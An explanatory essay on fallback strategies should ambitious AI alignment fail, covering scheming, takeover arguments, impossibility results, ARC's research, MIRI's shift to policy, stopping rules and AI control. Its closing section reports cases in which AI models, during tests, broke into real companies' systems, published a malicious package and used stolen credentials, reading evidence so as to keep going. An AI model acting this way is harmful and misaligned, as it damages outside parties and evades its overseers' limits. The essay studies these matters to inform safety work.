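# Fallback strategies if secure, competitive and scalable AI alignment cannot be achieved

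## What does it mean to demand secure, competitive and scalable alignment?

AI alignment is the problem of building AI systems that try to do what people want them to do. The problem exists because developers train modern AI systems rather than writing out their behaviour line by line. They choose examples, tasks and a way of scoring, and an algorithm adjusts the system's internal numbers until the scores are good. Developers can test the result, but they cannot fully predict what it will do in situations they never tested. This is a nuisance in a chatbot that drafts letters, but some researchers fear that with systems that can outplan their makers, humanity could lose control over its own future.

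Some of these researchers want alignment methods that hold up against an adversary, add almost nothing to the cost of AI and keep working however capable the systems become. Nobody has found such a method. If the search fails or takes too long, people will need a fallback, which is a way to reduce the danger from advanced AI without meeting all of these requirements. A fallback is hard to judge without knowing what the original requirements were and why researchers chose such a demanding goal.

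### Alignment, scheming and takeover

Much of the vocabulary comes from Paul Christiano, who once ran the language model alignment team at OpenAI (Filan, 2021). Christiano (2018), in *Clarifying "AI Alignment"*, gave a deliberately narrow definition, under which an AI is aligned with an operator if it is trying to do what the operator wants. Suppose a human assistant buys apples for a boss who prefers oranges, believing that the boss likes apples. Christiano would call this assistant aligned, because the assistant was trying to do what the boss wanted and only lacked the right information.

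The definition therefore separates motives from competence, since greater capability makes a system with the wrong aim better at pursuing it. Christiano (2020), in *Current work in AI alignment*, argued that competence may well improve with time, but that alignment is a separate problem that will probably persist as systems become more sophisticated.

The word "trying" is hard to define for an AI system. Christiano conceded that nobody quite knows how to apply words like "motive" to a trained system, and warned against simply inferring the motive from the training objective. Evolution selected humans for reproductive success, yet most people do not try to maximise their number of descendants. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) uses a definition that relies less on psychology. A system is aligned with its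 developers if it robustly pursues the objectives they intend, and misaligned if it pursues objectives they do not intend.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes two ways misalignment can arise without anyone intending harm. First, developers may reward a poor proxy for what they want. In one experiment, researchers gave AI systems feedback on their answers, and the systems got better at convincing human evaluators that their answers were correct, but not at answering correctly. Second, a system may learn the wrong goal even when the reward is sound. Researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that was always in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot. Getting the coin and going to that spot had produced identical behaviour during training, so the researchers could not have determined from the agent's training scores which goal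 it had learned.

A scheming AI, which hides its aims from its developers in order to pursue them later, creates a more dangerous form of the same ambiguity. In *Scheming AIs*, Carlsmith (2023) argued that if performing well in training is a good strategy for gaining power later, then a very wide variety of goals would give an AI a reason to do so, because power helps with most goals. He put the probability of such scheming at about 25%, assuming that developers use baseline methods to train goal-directed AIs sophisticated enough to scheme. This figure is his personal judgement, not a measurement. Whatever the probability, an aligned AI and a scheming AI would both pass the developers' tests, so passing is weak evidence that an AI is aligned.

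Uuk and colleagues examined 19 empirical studies and rated the case for strategic deception "weakly plausible", which describes the quality of the evidence and is not a probability. Several independent experiments have produced deceptive behaviour, but in artificial settings, and it remains unclear whether the models were pursuing a goal or matching a pattern in the prompt. The review also covers only models available up to mid-2025, which is a long time ago in this field. More recent work bears on whether developers would notice such behaviour. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) reports that standard alignment evaluations recently failed to distinguish production models from models that researchers had deliberately trained to be misaligned. A clean test result is therefore weak evidence that ordinary training has not produced schemers, though the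 finding does not show that it has.

People worry most about takeover, in which AI systems gain power that humans cannot take back. As Uuk and colleagues summarise the usual argument, nearly any goal is easier to reach for an agent that has more resources, stays switched on and cannot be corrected, so an AI that pursues its goals strongly enough will probably seek all of these. The argument does not assume that the AI wants power for its own sake. Experts disagree sharply about how likely takeover is. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, some regard even human extinction as plausible, while others expect that AI will never develop the necessary capabilities or that monitoring would catch dangerous behaviour in time.

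### The alignment tax

The Effective Altruism Forum's entry *alignment tax* defines the tax as the additional cost of making AI aligned, relative to unaligned AI, whether in money, delay or lost performance. markovial and Dakara, writing for the Alignment Forum, describe two extremes. With no tax, there is no reason to deploy an unaligned system, while with the maximum tax, aligning a system destroys all of its usefulness, so the choice is between unaligned AI and no benefit from AI. They expect the truth to lie somewhere in between, which is surely right but leaves the size of the tax almost entirely open.

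Current language models give some indication of the alignment tax. Developers first train a base model to predict text and then tune it to be helpful and well behaved. *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive* (2026) collects earlier findings that base models outperform their tuned versions on reasoning benchmarks, and that tuning makes a model's confidence match its accuracy less well and its outputs less varied. These losses come from today's tuning methods. Nobody can yet say how large the tax would be for a system that reliably tries to do what its operator wants, since nobody knows how to produce one.

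Christiano distinguished two ways to deal with the alignment tax. One is to get developers to accept it, for example by persuading them or helping them coordinate. The other is to reduce it, either by making existing algorithms easier to align or by improving algorithms that are already easy to align. With his three requirements, he took the second approach and tried to bring the tax close to zero.

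### The three requirements

In his February 2017 essay "Directions and desiderata for AI alignment", Christiano wrote that he was most interested in algorithms that are secure, competitive and scalable, and that he thought most research programmes were very unlikely to deliver them. Research that aims at all three properties together is called ambitious alignment.

A secure alignment method works acceptably even when an adversary influences the environment. Plenty of software falls short of this and does no harm, because engineers monitor it and fix what breaks. But when someone is looking for failures, testing until they stop appearing is not enough. Suppose a bank trains an AI agent to refuse payments to unapproved accounts, and the agent handles 10,000 ordinary test requests without a failure. Its failure rate could still be as high as about 3 in 10,000 (at the usual 95% confidence level),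 so a thief who sent a million similar requests could get as many as 300 through. The thief could raise that success rate by varying the wording, keeping whatever comes closest to working and starting again from there.

Christiano assumed that AI systems would perform badly in the worst case. He hoped only that no bad input would make one actively try to hurt people, at least as long as people keep physical control of the hardware and the training process. But he still wanted researchers to design for a world in which nature behaves like an adversary. He held that observation alone could never establish that a method meets this standard, so someone must also give an argument for why it works.

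A competitive method adds little cost or performance loss compared with the best unaligned AI. Christiano remarked that it is easy to avoid building an unsafe AI by building a spreadsheet instead. A method's competitiveness depends on how much one gives up to make the AI safe. Requiring a person to approve every action an AI agent takes, for example, might prevent many accidents, but the agent could then work no faster than the person reads. A developer that required this would fall far behind one that did not. Pistillo and colleagues cite an estimate by the AI company Anthropic that sessions with its model Claude are already idle around 80% of the time, waiting for human input. Anthropic's automated monitors flag roughly 100,000 transcripts of agent activity per week, and human staff review about 50 of them.

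Christiano also gave a more precise test, in which an alignment strategy succeeds if its additional costs are sublinear, meaning that they grow more slowly than the total resources that go into an AI system. Let n be that total, and let c(n) be the part that goes to alignment, including research and the extra expense of running the aligned system. The strategy passes if c(n)/n falls towards zero as n grows.

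If the alignment overhead is the square root of n, it is 100 at n = 10,000, or 1% of the total, and 1,000 at n = 1,000,000, or 0.1%. The overhead grows tenfold while the system grows a hundredfold, so its share of the total keeps shrinking as n increases. A constant overhead of 20% fails because its share stays the same at every size.

| Overhead c(n) | Share at n = 10,000 | Share at n = 1,000,000 | Passes? |
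|---|---|---|---|
| √n | 1% | 0.1% | Yes |
| 50√n | 50% | 5% | Yes |
| 0.2n | 20% | 20% | No |
| n / log₁₀ n | 25% | 16.7% | Yes |

The lower rows of the table show what the test leaves out. A method that needs 50√n takes half the budget at n = 10,000 but still passes, because its share drops below 20% once n exceeds 62,500 and keeps falling. Passing it is reasonable if the dangerous systems are the large ones. The n / log₁₀ n method also passes, but its share is still above 8% when n reaches a trillion, and a developer in a close race might not wait that long. The test therefore describes a trend and does not guarantee that a method's share will be small when somebody has to decide whether to use it.

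A scalable method keeps working as the underlying learning systems become much more powerful. Hand-written reward functions are the standard example of a method that doesn't scale. For example, a cleaning robot might be rewarded for how little dirt its camera detects. A weak robot can only earn the reward by cleaning, while a stronger one may find that it can cover the camera. Both robots have the same reward, which measures visible dirt rather than actual dirt, but only the stronger one can exploit the difference. Christiano thought that scalability probably rules out every approach built on hand-engineered rewards, and he expected it to rule out most attempts to write assumptions about human values into a system by hand.

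A method that fails to scale can also become uncompetitive, even if each version adds little overhead when run. If the method breaks with each new generation of AI, researchers have to repair it each time, and the repairs count towards c(n).

### Why ask for so much?

Christiano had two main reasons for these requirements, and the one that runs through the whole essay is that he distrusts his own field's optimism. Alignment researchers are working on systems that do not exist yet, so they can very easily conclude that a promising method will probably be good enough. Each requirement replaces that guess with a question they can answer now. For example, it is fairly easy to tell whether a method is plausibly competitive, but very hard to tell exactly how uncompetitive it will be if it is not. Likewise, it is hard to predict when a method that does not scale will break down.

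He argued that people who expect the problem to get easier once more computing power is available should be able to explain how that power would help. A precise enough explanation would itself be a scalable alignment proposal.

The optimistic guess would matter less if there were time to correct it. Engineers normally find a technology's faults by using it, which works because technology has tended to change slowly compared with human judgement and planning. Christiano thought powerful AI might well arrive during or after a period of acceleration, especially if AI took over much of AI research. This was speculation in 2017, but by August 2026 AI agents were leading 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development work, up from less than 1% in February, according to company figures that Pistillo and colleagues cite. People still set the broad direction and make the consequential decisions, but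 the case for methods that keep working when capabilities change rapidly looks considerably stronger than when Christiano made it.

His other reason is competition. A developer cannot simply adopt a less efficient method alone, because the most efficient systems will then come from whoever is willing to accept the largest risk of catastrophe. Regulation could prevent this within a country, though Christiano thought even that would be very difficult. It is harder still between countries, because a government that handicapped its own AI industry could see a less prudent rival overtake it. Keeping a less efficient method in use therefore requires something close to global coordination. Christiano expected that society would be able and willing to accept some loss of efficiency for alignment, but he wanted researchers to keep the loss small because every increase makes coordination harder.

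These are good reasons for researchers to aim high, but weaker reasons to think that anything less will end in disaster. A method with a known flaw might never receive an input that exposes it, and the leading developers might accept a 20% tax. In *What is it to solve the alignment problem?*, Carlsmith defines success more modestly. His definition does not require the ability to scale safely to ever more superintelligent systems, or to keep pace with extremely incautious competitors. He also wants to keep open the option of giving up some of AI's benefits for safety. Meeting Christiano's requirements would make such sacrifices largely unnecessary.

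### If the requirements cannot be met

Christiano allowed that his requirements might be infeasible. In 2017 he saw no fundamental obstruction and thought there was a significant probability that researchers could meet them, perhaps after weakening them slightly. If there is an obstruction, he wanted researchers to understand it in detail, since that knowledge could guide less ambitious alignment work and help people build institutions to cope with whatever limits remain. (Whether anyone could recognise such an obstruction is itself in dispute.)

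Almost ten years later, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls alignment an open scientific problem, and Pistillo and colleagues quote the leadership of a frontier AI company as admitting that "no lab has solved alignment and monitoring to a sufficient degree". Testing has also become harder. Casper and Mindermann (2026), in *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, list AI behaviour that undermines human control as a major practical challenge to safety testing. Developers are building more capable systems without waiting for a solution, so safety may have to depend partly on fallbacks, whether or not ambitious alignment eventually succeeds.

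There are four main candidates for a fallback strategy. Developers can use AI control, which means surrounding an AI with safety measures meant to prevent catastrophe even if the AI is misaligned and works against them. They can limit capabilities by restricting what an AI system can do, know or reach. They can build narrow systems, which handle a bounded set of tasks and do not combine broad competence with autonomy. Or they can slow down, alone or with others, by delaying the development of more capable AI.

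## How would anyone know that the requirements cannot be met?

Christiano wanted to keep his three requirements unless researchers found a fundamental obstruction. People may turn to a fallback long before anyone finds one, and for quite different reasons. Someone might prove that no method can be secure, competitive and scalable at once. Without a proof, researchers might still understand why every approach they know fails, or they might fail for decades without understanding why. Powerful AI might also arrive while they are still looking for a method.

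Only a proof justifies calling alignment impossible, and only for the cases it covers. A good explanation of why every known approach fails is nearly as strong, but someone may later think of an approach it doesn't cover. If attempts fail for unknown reasons or researchers run out of time, the most anyone can conclude is that alignment hasn't been achieved yet. The difference affects what a fallback must do. It has to last for as long as anyone could build dangerous AI if ambitious alignment is impossible, but only until researchers finish if they just need more time, provided someone keeps funding them.

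### Theorems about every possible program

Some theorems in computer science seem to show that the requirements cannot be met. Henry Rice proved in 1953 that no algorithm can correctly decide for every program whether its behaviour has a given property, if some programs have the property and others lack it. *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) applies this to AI and concludes that, if safety is such a property, no verifier can certify safe behaviour over an unlimited range of inputs. It also argues from Gödel's incompleteness theorem that a system may be safe even though a given formal framework cannot prove it.

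Both arguments concern what one procedure can do for every possible system. Developers only need to build one system that they can show to be safe, and they can choose a design that makes this easier. Similarly, no tool can decide for every program whether it will eventually stop, but it is easy to see that a program that only prints ten numbers will.

### Nayebi's barriers

Aran Nayebi's *Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human-AI Alignment* (2025) analyzes how much communication alignment requires. In its model, N agents, some human and some AI, have to agree about M objectives. Each objective gives a score to each of D possible states of the world. The agents start with different beliefs about which state is real. They exchange messages and update their beliefs until their estimates of every score differ by at most ε, with probability at least 1 − δ. For example, a person and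 an AI might have to agree to within 0.01, on a scale from 0 to 1, at least 95% of the time.

The basic version generously assumes that the agents are perfectly rational, have unlimited computing power and want to reach agreement. Nayebi reasons that whatever is inefficient under these conditions will be no easier with real people and AI systems.

Even so, Nayebi proves that some objectives require on the order of MN² log(1/ε) bits of communication, whatever protocol the agents use. In the simplest case of the proof, one person and one AI each have a secret number, drawn at random from a huge range, and the objective is the sum of the two numbers, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1. Neither can estimate the sum without learning something about the other's number. If one of them sends t bits, the probability that they agree is at most 2ε × 2ᵗ. With ε at 0.01, five bits allow agreement at most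 64% of the time, so they need at least six to reach 95%. Each additional objective has new secret numbers and needs six more bits, so the total grows in proportion to M.

Nayebi concludes that encoding "all human values" in an AI is intractable, and that people will have to shorten their list of objectives or prioritize it. But at six bits each, a thousand objectives of this kind would take 6,000 bits, about as much as a paragraph of plain text, and a million would take less than a megabyte. The bound becomes prohibitive only when the number of independent objectives is astronomical, as it would be if every possible state of the world needed its own objective. The bound applies wherever the bits come from, but developers already train language models on far more than a megabyte of text about what people want.

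The bound also does not conflict with Christiano's test for competitiveness. An overhead proportional to the number of objectives still shrinks as a share of the budget if the budget grows faster than that number.

Nayebi and Christiano also define alignment differently. Nayebi's theorem is about agreement, but Christiano's apple-buying assistant counted as aligned without agreeing with the boss about fruit. An AI like that could ask before it did anything drastic, and the theorem does not show that it would be expensive to build.

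The results for agents with limited computing power look much worse. For two agents with one task, a single possible state and very loose standards of agreement, Nayebi calculates a step count about 26 billion digits long. This is an upper bound on the running time of one protocol, so it does not show that agreement must take that long. Nayebi also derives lower bounds that grow exponentially with D for agents that learn by sampling and have to get rare states right.

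These are the lower bounds that matter for security. Developers who train and test on a finite number of samples will see few or none of the rare states in which an objective goes badly wrong. Nayebi infers that reward hacking (exploiting flaws in the reward instead of doing the task) is inevitable somewhere in a large enough space of states. The bank's payment agent is one example of this problem, which seriously limits any method that consists of sampling behaviour and correcting it.

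Nayebi's theorems do not show that the failures must be catastrophic, or that methods that analyse a system's inner workings must also fail. Nayebi recommends concentrating oversight on safety-critical cases, which would be pointless if the theorems ruled out every method good enough for practical use. Ruling out ambitious alignment would require proving that every competitive, scalable method leaves some input that makes the AI actively try to harm people, and Nayebi's results are far from showing this.

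### Finding neither a method nor an obstruction

Researchers could also come to understand why their methods fail without proving anything about all possible methods. This has happened with P versus NP, which is roughly the question of whether computers can quickly solve every problem whose solutions they can quickly check. *How Hard a Problem is Alignment?* recounts that mathematicians have ruled out three broad approaches to it. This was progress because it showed researchers where not to look, but the question remained open, and they went on to look for techniques that had not been ruled out.

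Alignment has no barriers as clear-cut as these, and it may never have any. When the Alignment Forum republished Christiano's essay, a commenter (probably the alignment researcher Rohin Shah) accepted that the requirements might be impossible to meet but doubted that anyone would find this out. Researchers might work on robustness for several years without producing a secure system or finding a fundamental obstruction. Meanwhile, ordinary AI systems might prove robust enough never to fail catastrophically, which would make most of that work useless. The commenter thought that finding an obstruction would depend mainly on conceptual thinking and was pessimistic about that, but not very confident, because conceptual thinking has occasionally been very important.

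This is a good objection to Christiano's policy, which doesn't say when people who find no answer either way should give up. It is a weaker reason to stop looking. The years of work are useless only if ordinary systems turn out to be safe, and until those systems are powerful, researchers who are stuck cannot tell whether the systems will be safe or will eventually kill people.

The years already spent on alignment without solving it are weak evidence about whether it can be solved. *How Hard a Problem is Alignment?* uses chatbots to estimate the effort so far at between 3,600 and 27,000 person-years, spread over 25 years. By the same crude method, making steam engines safe took 15,000 to 30,000 person-years, and rocketry up to the end of the Apollo programme took about 3.5 million. Unless the alignment estimate is too low by a factor of more than a hundred, nobody can claim that an Apollo-sized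 effort has failed.

Person-years are a poor measure, though, if the problem needs a new idea. The same essay puts the work on P versus NP at only 3,000 to 6,000 person-years, and few people would expect a large number of engineers to have solved it. Somebody who thinks alignment is like this will not be reassured that the field is small, or conclude from slow progress that the problem is insoluble.

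### A bet that might fail quickly

Christiano has since gone back to theoretical work, on a project that might fail within a year if it fails at all. In *Returning to ARC* (2026), he announced that he was again running the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit that looks for mathematical explanations of how neural networks behave. He guessed that there is a 20–30% chance that, before AI is broadly superhuman, developers will no longer be able to use existing methods of alignment and control to get competitive work out of an AI without it taking over.

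Christiano's reason is that the existing methods might all fail together. Researchers who try to shape what a model learns are betting that the details of training matter, but very capable models might learn to game their training whatever the details. Monitoring stops working once people cannot recognise malicious behaviour even when someone points it out. And a developer who detects misalignment may have no good response. This is roughly the account that would justify calling a whole family of methods hopeless, but Christiano says only that the methods may fail in this way, and he thinks they probably won't.

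The other 70–80% includes an outcome that Christiano thinks fairly likely, in which existing methods could work in principle but developers apply them too badly to prevent a takeover. One commenter found the estimate confusing, since the methods do not align even today's systems. Christiano replied that today's developers are nowhere near the limits of what the methods can do. If he is right, failures in the coming years will be hard to interpret, because a method that cannot work and one that nobody has seriously tried produce much the same incidents.

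ARC's plan, which Christiano regards as a backup in case more conventional methods fail, has three steps. Researchers first find a mechanistic explanation of a network's behaviour in training, based on its internal workings rather than its outputs. They then use the explanation to predict what the network will do in new situations, and finally build those predictions into the training objective. A model that tells the truth only when it believes it is in training would pass any behavioural test it recognised, but a good enough explanation would reveal that its honesty depends on that belief, and training could penalise that dependence.

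The plan depends on two assumptions. The first is that every computational phenomenon has a good explanation. If simulated billiard balls keep gathering at one side of the table, physicists assume that there is a reason and that they can find it. Christiano notes that people have eventually succeeded in essentially every such case, and he thinks it very likely that neural networks are no different. The second assumption is that explaining a behaviour is not much harder than finding it. Training finds complicated behaviours by automatic search, so a similar search might find the explanations with a similar amount of computation. Christiano thinks the chance that this second assumption holds is less than 50%.

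One worry about the first bet is that some of what a network does has no explanation inside the network. For example, a language model follows "Barack" with "Obama" because of American politics. ARC hopes to separate what a model has learned about the world, which researchers would take as given, from the computation the model performs with that knowledge, which they would have to explain. ARC has yet to show that this separation works for models trained on real-world data.

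In *Competing with sampling* (2025), ARC described the more concrete goal of beating random sampling at estimating what a network will do. For example, the probability of rolling twelve sixes with twelve dice is about 1 in 2.2 billion, so estimating it by rolling dice and counting would take billions of attempts. Anyone who knows how dice work can instead calculate it as (1/6)^12. *Low probability estimation*, a talk on ARC's research, gives the general conjecture that, for any quantity random sampling can estimate, some mechanistic algorithm can do at least as well. If this holds for large trained networks, it would offer a way around the problem of rare states, since researchers could estimate how often a model does something terrible without waiting for it to happen.

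Some early evidence supports this approach. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026) reports that the approach clearly beats sampling on wide networks of a simple type. ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* explains that the algorithm passes an approximate probability distribution through the network instead of running it on particular inputs. But these networks have random weights, so they have no learned structure to explain. According to Christiano, ARC cannot yet explain even the simplest trained networks to its own standard.

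The bet that explanations exist would be hard to refute. A regularity that nobody could explain would count against it, but someone cleverer might still find the explanation. The bet about how much computing power explanations require is easier to test. If, as networks grow, explaining them takes more and more computing power relative to training them, the method will not be competitive. Christiano has said that ARC is prepared to drop a method that scales worse than training does.

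Christiano gives ARC about a 10% chance of reaching its most ambitious goals before AI makes its researchers' labour obsolete. If ARC is going to fail, he thinks there is a significant probability that it will find out within 6–12 months. That answers part of the commenter's worry, since researchers would then not have to spend a decade on the agenda without knowing that it fails.

ARC's failure would be only weak evidence about alignment in general, because a project with a 10% chance of success will probably fail anyway. Suppose someone thinks there is a 50% chance that the three requirements can be met, and that ARC can succeed only if they can. Learning that ARC had failed should lower that 50% to about 44%. A demonstration of why mechanistic explanation takes too many resources would be much more informative, because other researchers could check whether their own methods have the same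 problem.

### MIRI's change of course

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Berkeley nonprofit that Eliezer Yudkowsky co-founded in 2000, worked on aligning smarter-than-human AI for well over a decade before it made stopping such AI its priority. It began with foundational mathematics and added a more engineering-heavy programme in 2017. By December 2020, neither Yudkowsky nor Nate Soares had enough hope in the newer programme to keep it as their main focus, and Soares wrote that in that sense it had "largely failed". In its strategy update, MIRI (2024) put policy and communications ahead of research. It now wants governments to halt progress towards smarter-than-human AI, and Scher, Abecassis and colleagues have drafted terms for such a halt in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*.

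MIRI said it scaled back its research because the field was very unlikely to make progress quickly enough. It did not claim to have discovered that alignment is impossible. In autumn 2023, its researchers' median forecast was that artificial general intelligence was nine years away. MIRI kept a smaller research programme going and said that it would be an enormous tragedy if humanity never built superintelligence. It wants AI development to stop until someone has solved the alignment problem, which suggests it believes the problem can be solved.

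Soares and Yudkowsky hold a stronger view, which the update mentions but does not argue for. They think humanity should find ways to make people smarter before it attempts technical alignment. If they are right, the problem is too hard for anyone now alive, but not impossible to solve.

One commenter on the update thought that MIRI was reading too much into the lack of progress. By the commenter's count, only ten to twenty people had ever developed original approaches to alignment, and many of them shared the same background assumptions. Physicists in the late 1800s spent decades searching for the ether because they assumed absolute rest existed, and their field must have looked stuck until Einstein dropped that assumption. The comparison is fair, but MIRI's argument concerned the next decade or so, and nobody can count on a similar breakthrough in that time.

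After ChatGPT's release, policymakers and the public took the risk of extinction more seriously than MIRI had expected, so a halt began to look slightly less hopeless just as research was looking more hopeless. MIRI still called its policy efforts "very unlikely to save us", but it rated every other plan lower.

Christiano bases his choice on a similar comparison, but with different estimates. He thinks there is a less than even chance that anyone could delay uncontrollable AI by four years, even after dramatic evidence of danger, so he would rather prepare a new method now. MIRI doubts that research will succeed unless policy gives it more time. Both think their own plan is unlikely to work, and both could change their minds if AI progress slowed or governments became more willing to act, even if nobody learned anything new about whether alignment is possible.

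### Stopping rules at an AI company

An AI company has a stronger reason than a nonprofit to decide in advance what would make it change its plans, because it will face commercial pressure to carry on when the time comes. Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) describes three scenarios. In the optimistic one, existing training techniques are largely sufficient for alignment. In the intermediate one, catastrophe is a real possibility, but a substantial scientific and engineering effort can prevent it. In the pessimistic one, safety is "an essentially unsolvable problem", and nobody should develop very advanced AI. Anthropic said its role would then be to gather evidence that safety techniques cannot prevent catastrophe, and to warn others. If the situation were only nearly that bad, the right response might be to halt AI progress while safety research continued.

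Anthropic warned that a pessimistic scenario might look like an optimistic one until very powerful systems exist, and that the signs "may be sudden and hard to spot". It therefore decided to assume that it might be in a pessimistic scenario unless it had sufficient evidence that it was not. This puts the burden of proof in the right place, but Anthropic did not specify what evidence would be sufficient. It also planned to treat the failure of its own safety techniques as a key indicator that the problem is insoluble. That inference is weak without an explanation of why the techniques failed, and critics of a halt would quickly point this out.

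Sam Bowman, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, came closer to a working procedure in *Putting up Bumpers* (2025). In his proposal, a developer trains a model and then audits it with many largely independent methods, such as inspecting its internal representations and trying to provoke bad behaviour. If an audit finds a warning sign, the developer looks for the cause, rewinds the training as far as necessary and tries again. Monitoring continues after release. If the attempts keep failing in consistent ways, the developer should change plans and try to explain why alignment seems intractable.

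Bowman argues for this approach mostly because he doubts that theorists will soon be able to predict whether a particular attempt at alignment will succeed, and he expects developers to need an answer within a few years. He largely gives up on the principled arguments for safety that Christiano's security requirement calls for. He restricts the proposal to early systems of roughly human-expert ability and expects its assumptions to start failing beyond that.

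The instruction to stop after repeated, consistent failure leaves much to judgement. A warning sign counts if it persuades well-informed experts that the model is less aligned than they expected, or that there is a non-negligible chance that it is severely misaligned. Bowman adds that these judgements must take competition into account, and that a developer can prudently investigate more risks, in more depth, if its rivals are not already taking much greater risks. This may be realistic, but it means that the same evidence could stop a developer with a comfortable lead but not one in a close race, where a stopping rule would be most useful.

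Retrying also weakens the test. Suppose that every version of a model is misaligned, and that each has a 1% chance of passing the audits by luck. The chance that at least one version has passed is about 39% after 50 attempts and about 87% after 200. The developer would then release a misaligned model that had passed its audits. Bowman thinks that a developer with excellent versions of all the audits might retry thousands of times without much harm, but that with only two or three of them, even a handful of retries could lead to failure.

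A lot therefore depends on how well the audits detect misalignment. In 2025, Bowman thought detection seemed tractable. Pistillo and colleagues have since reported that standard evaluations failed, which makes this harder to believe, at least for audits of that kind.

Neither Anthropic's scenarios nor Bowman's procedure includes a measurable trigger. MIRI wants a halt to last until humanity has justified confidence in its understanding, but concedes that regulators may struggle to recognise that point. ARC comes closest, because it can measure whether its estimates beat sampling for a given amount of computing power. Christiano forecasts that he might know in 6–12 months, but he has not committed to stopping then.

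A developer could set a better rule than any of these. Before training began, it could publish the maximum number of times it would retry and the share of deliberately misaligned models that its audits would have to catch. Bowman already recommends that red teams build such models to test the audits. The developer would then have to give a reason for departing from those numbers, instead of leaving its experts free to decide each time that another attempt was worth making. The numbers would be somewhat arbitrary, and meeting them would not prove that a model was aligned.

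## Can AI that may be misaligned be used safely?

A developer that cannot tell whether its model is aligned can still use the model if it is confident that the model could not cause a catastrophe, whatever its aims. This approach is called AI control. Banks do roughly the same with their staff. They cannot be sure that every cashier is honest, so they make sure that no cashier could empty the vault alone.

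Control is attractive because a model's abilities are easier to measure than its motives. A developer that relies on control does not have to tell an aligned model from a scheming one. The developer assumes the worst about the model's aims and asks what harm the model is able to do without being caught or stopped.

Redwood Research's *The case for ensuring that powerful AIs are controlled* recommends control specifically against scheming. Redwood, a nonprofit that developed much of the approach, thinks developers could reach an adequate standard of control without a fundamental research breakthrough, at least for the first AIs useful enough to transform research. It doesn't claim this for wildly superintelligent AI. Control works only while people, helped by weaker AIs they have reason to trust, can keep up with what the strongest AI is doing. It could therefore work for decades if AI stopped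 improving, or for months if AI improved quickly.

### What control needs

Using a possibly misaligned AI safely requires a sound estimate of what it can do, because a restriction that stops one model may not stop a slightly stronger one. Such estimates are hard to get right. METR (2026), an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, reviewed Anthropic's argument that its model Claude Opus 4.6 was unlikely to cause a catastrophe through sabotage. METR agreed that the risk was "very low but not negligible", but it considered several of the supporting claims weak. It was confident partly because the public had already been using the model for weeks without a major incident. Public use is reasonable evidence about a released model, but a developer relying on control needs an estimate before the model is used.

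In May 2026, METR reviewed Anthropic's related argument that its models posed very little catastrophic risk by automating research and development, and concluded that Anthropic's report did not adequately support it. METR did not find that the risk was high, but Anthropic could not show that it was low even after giving the reviewers non-public material.

The developer's computers have to be secure against the AI as well as outsiders. This is difficult for a company whose AI agents write its code and help run its systems, because the agents need broad access to do those jobs. The developer also has to monitor what the AI does quickly enough to intervene. Anthropic's staff can read only a tiny fraction of the transcripts that its monitors flag, so most of the monitoring has to be automated.

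People must also be able to judge the AI's work. An AI that does safety research for its developer could cause harm by making the research subtly wrong, and securing the servers would not prevent that. As AI gets better at research, fewer people will be able to check its work, and those who can will need longer.

Finally, the developer has to be willing to stop using the model. Catching a model attempting sabotage achieves little if the developer fixes that one problem and keeps using it. Anthropic halted its cybersecurity tests on the day it found signs of trouble in July 2026, which is encouraging. But halting some tests is a far smaller sacrifice than withdrawing the company's best model while a rival is a few months behind.

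### A second line of defence

Developers can combine control with efforts to align the model. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan et al., 2025) describes Google DeepMind's two lines of defence against misalignment. The first is to align the model through better training and better oversight of its behaviour. The second is to use security measures, such as monitoring and access restrictions, to limit the harm if the model is misaligned anyway.

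Two imperfect defences can be much better than one. If training goes dangerously wrong one time in ten and the security measures are inadequate one time in ten, both fail together only one time in a hundred, provided the failures are unrelated. But they could be related. A developer in a hurry may skimp on both, and a model that is more capable than anyone realised may be harder both to align and to contain. If the security measures fail in exactly the cases where training does, the risk is still one in ten.

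DeepMind's approach also assumes a first line of defence, which is aligning the model. If nobody finds an adequate alignment method, the second line has to prevent harm on its own.

### The break-ins of 2026

*An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, which Anthropic published in September 2026, describes four cases in which its Claude models broke into real outside systems during tests. In each test, the model had to break into a machine in a made-up scenario and retrieve a hidden piece of information. Anthropic told the models that they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. Anthropic had also removed the usual cybersecurity safeguards to measure what the models could do without them.

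Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that had the same name as the fictional target. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package in the public repository from which most Python programmers install software. Fifteen real systems installed it, and the model used credentials from one of them to enter a security company's database. An internal research model broke into another company's systems, then recognised that they were real and stopped. When Anthropic reran parts of this episode, the model usually carried on, so it may have stopped only by chance. In the remaining case, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after it was unable to abort its task.

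In *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), Anthropic first described the three cases then known as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. The models had apparently believed that everything they attacked was part of a simulation. By September, Anthropic thought it had relied too heavily on what Claude said it believed. In reruns, stronger evidence that the internet was real barely changed the behavior of Mythos 5, which stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic concluded that its models had interpreted the evidence in ways that let them continue, and had been reckless in pursuing their tasks. It found no goals beyond the assigned task and no attempt to conceal anything.

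This change of mind is a good argument for control. Anthropic had complete records of what its models did and wrote, but still misjudged their motives at first. By contrast, anyone could have checked that the internet connection was open.

Unfortunately, nobody did check. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) admits that the company had largely relied on a single layer of defence, the configuration of the test environment. It had reviewed only a sample of most test transcripts, and only after the fact. Anthropic did not find the January incident with Opus 4.6 until August. The two victims it reached in July had not noticed anything either.

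METR's assessment of Opus 4.6 drew some confidence from the lack of major incidents after the model's release. By the time of the assessment, an early version had already broken into outside systems in the January incident, and nobody had noticed. The break-in happened in a test and not in public use, so METR's statement was correct, but a lack of known incidents is weaker evidence when nobody is reliably looking for them.

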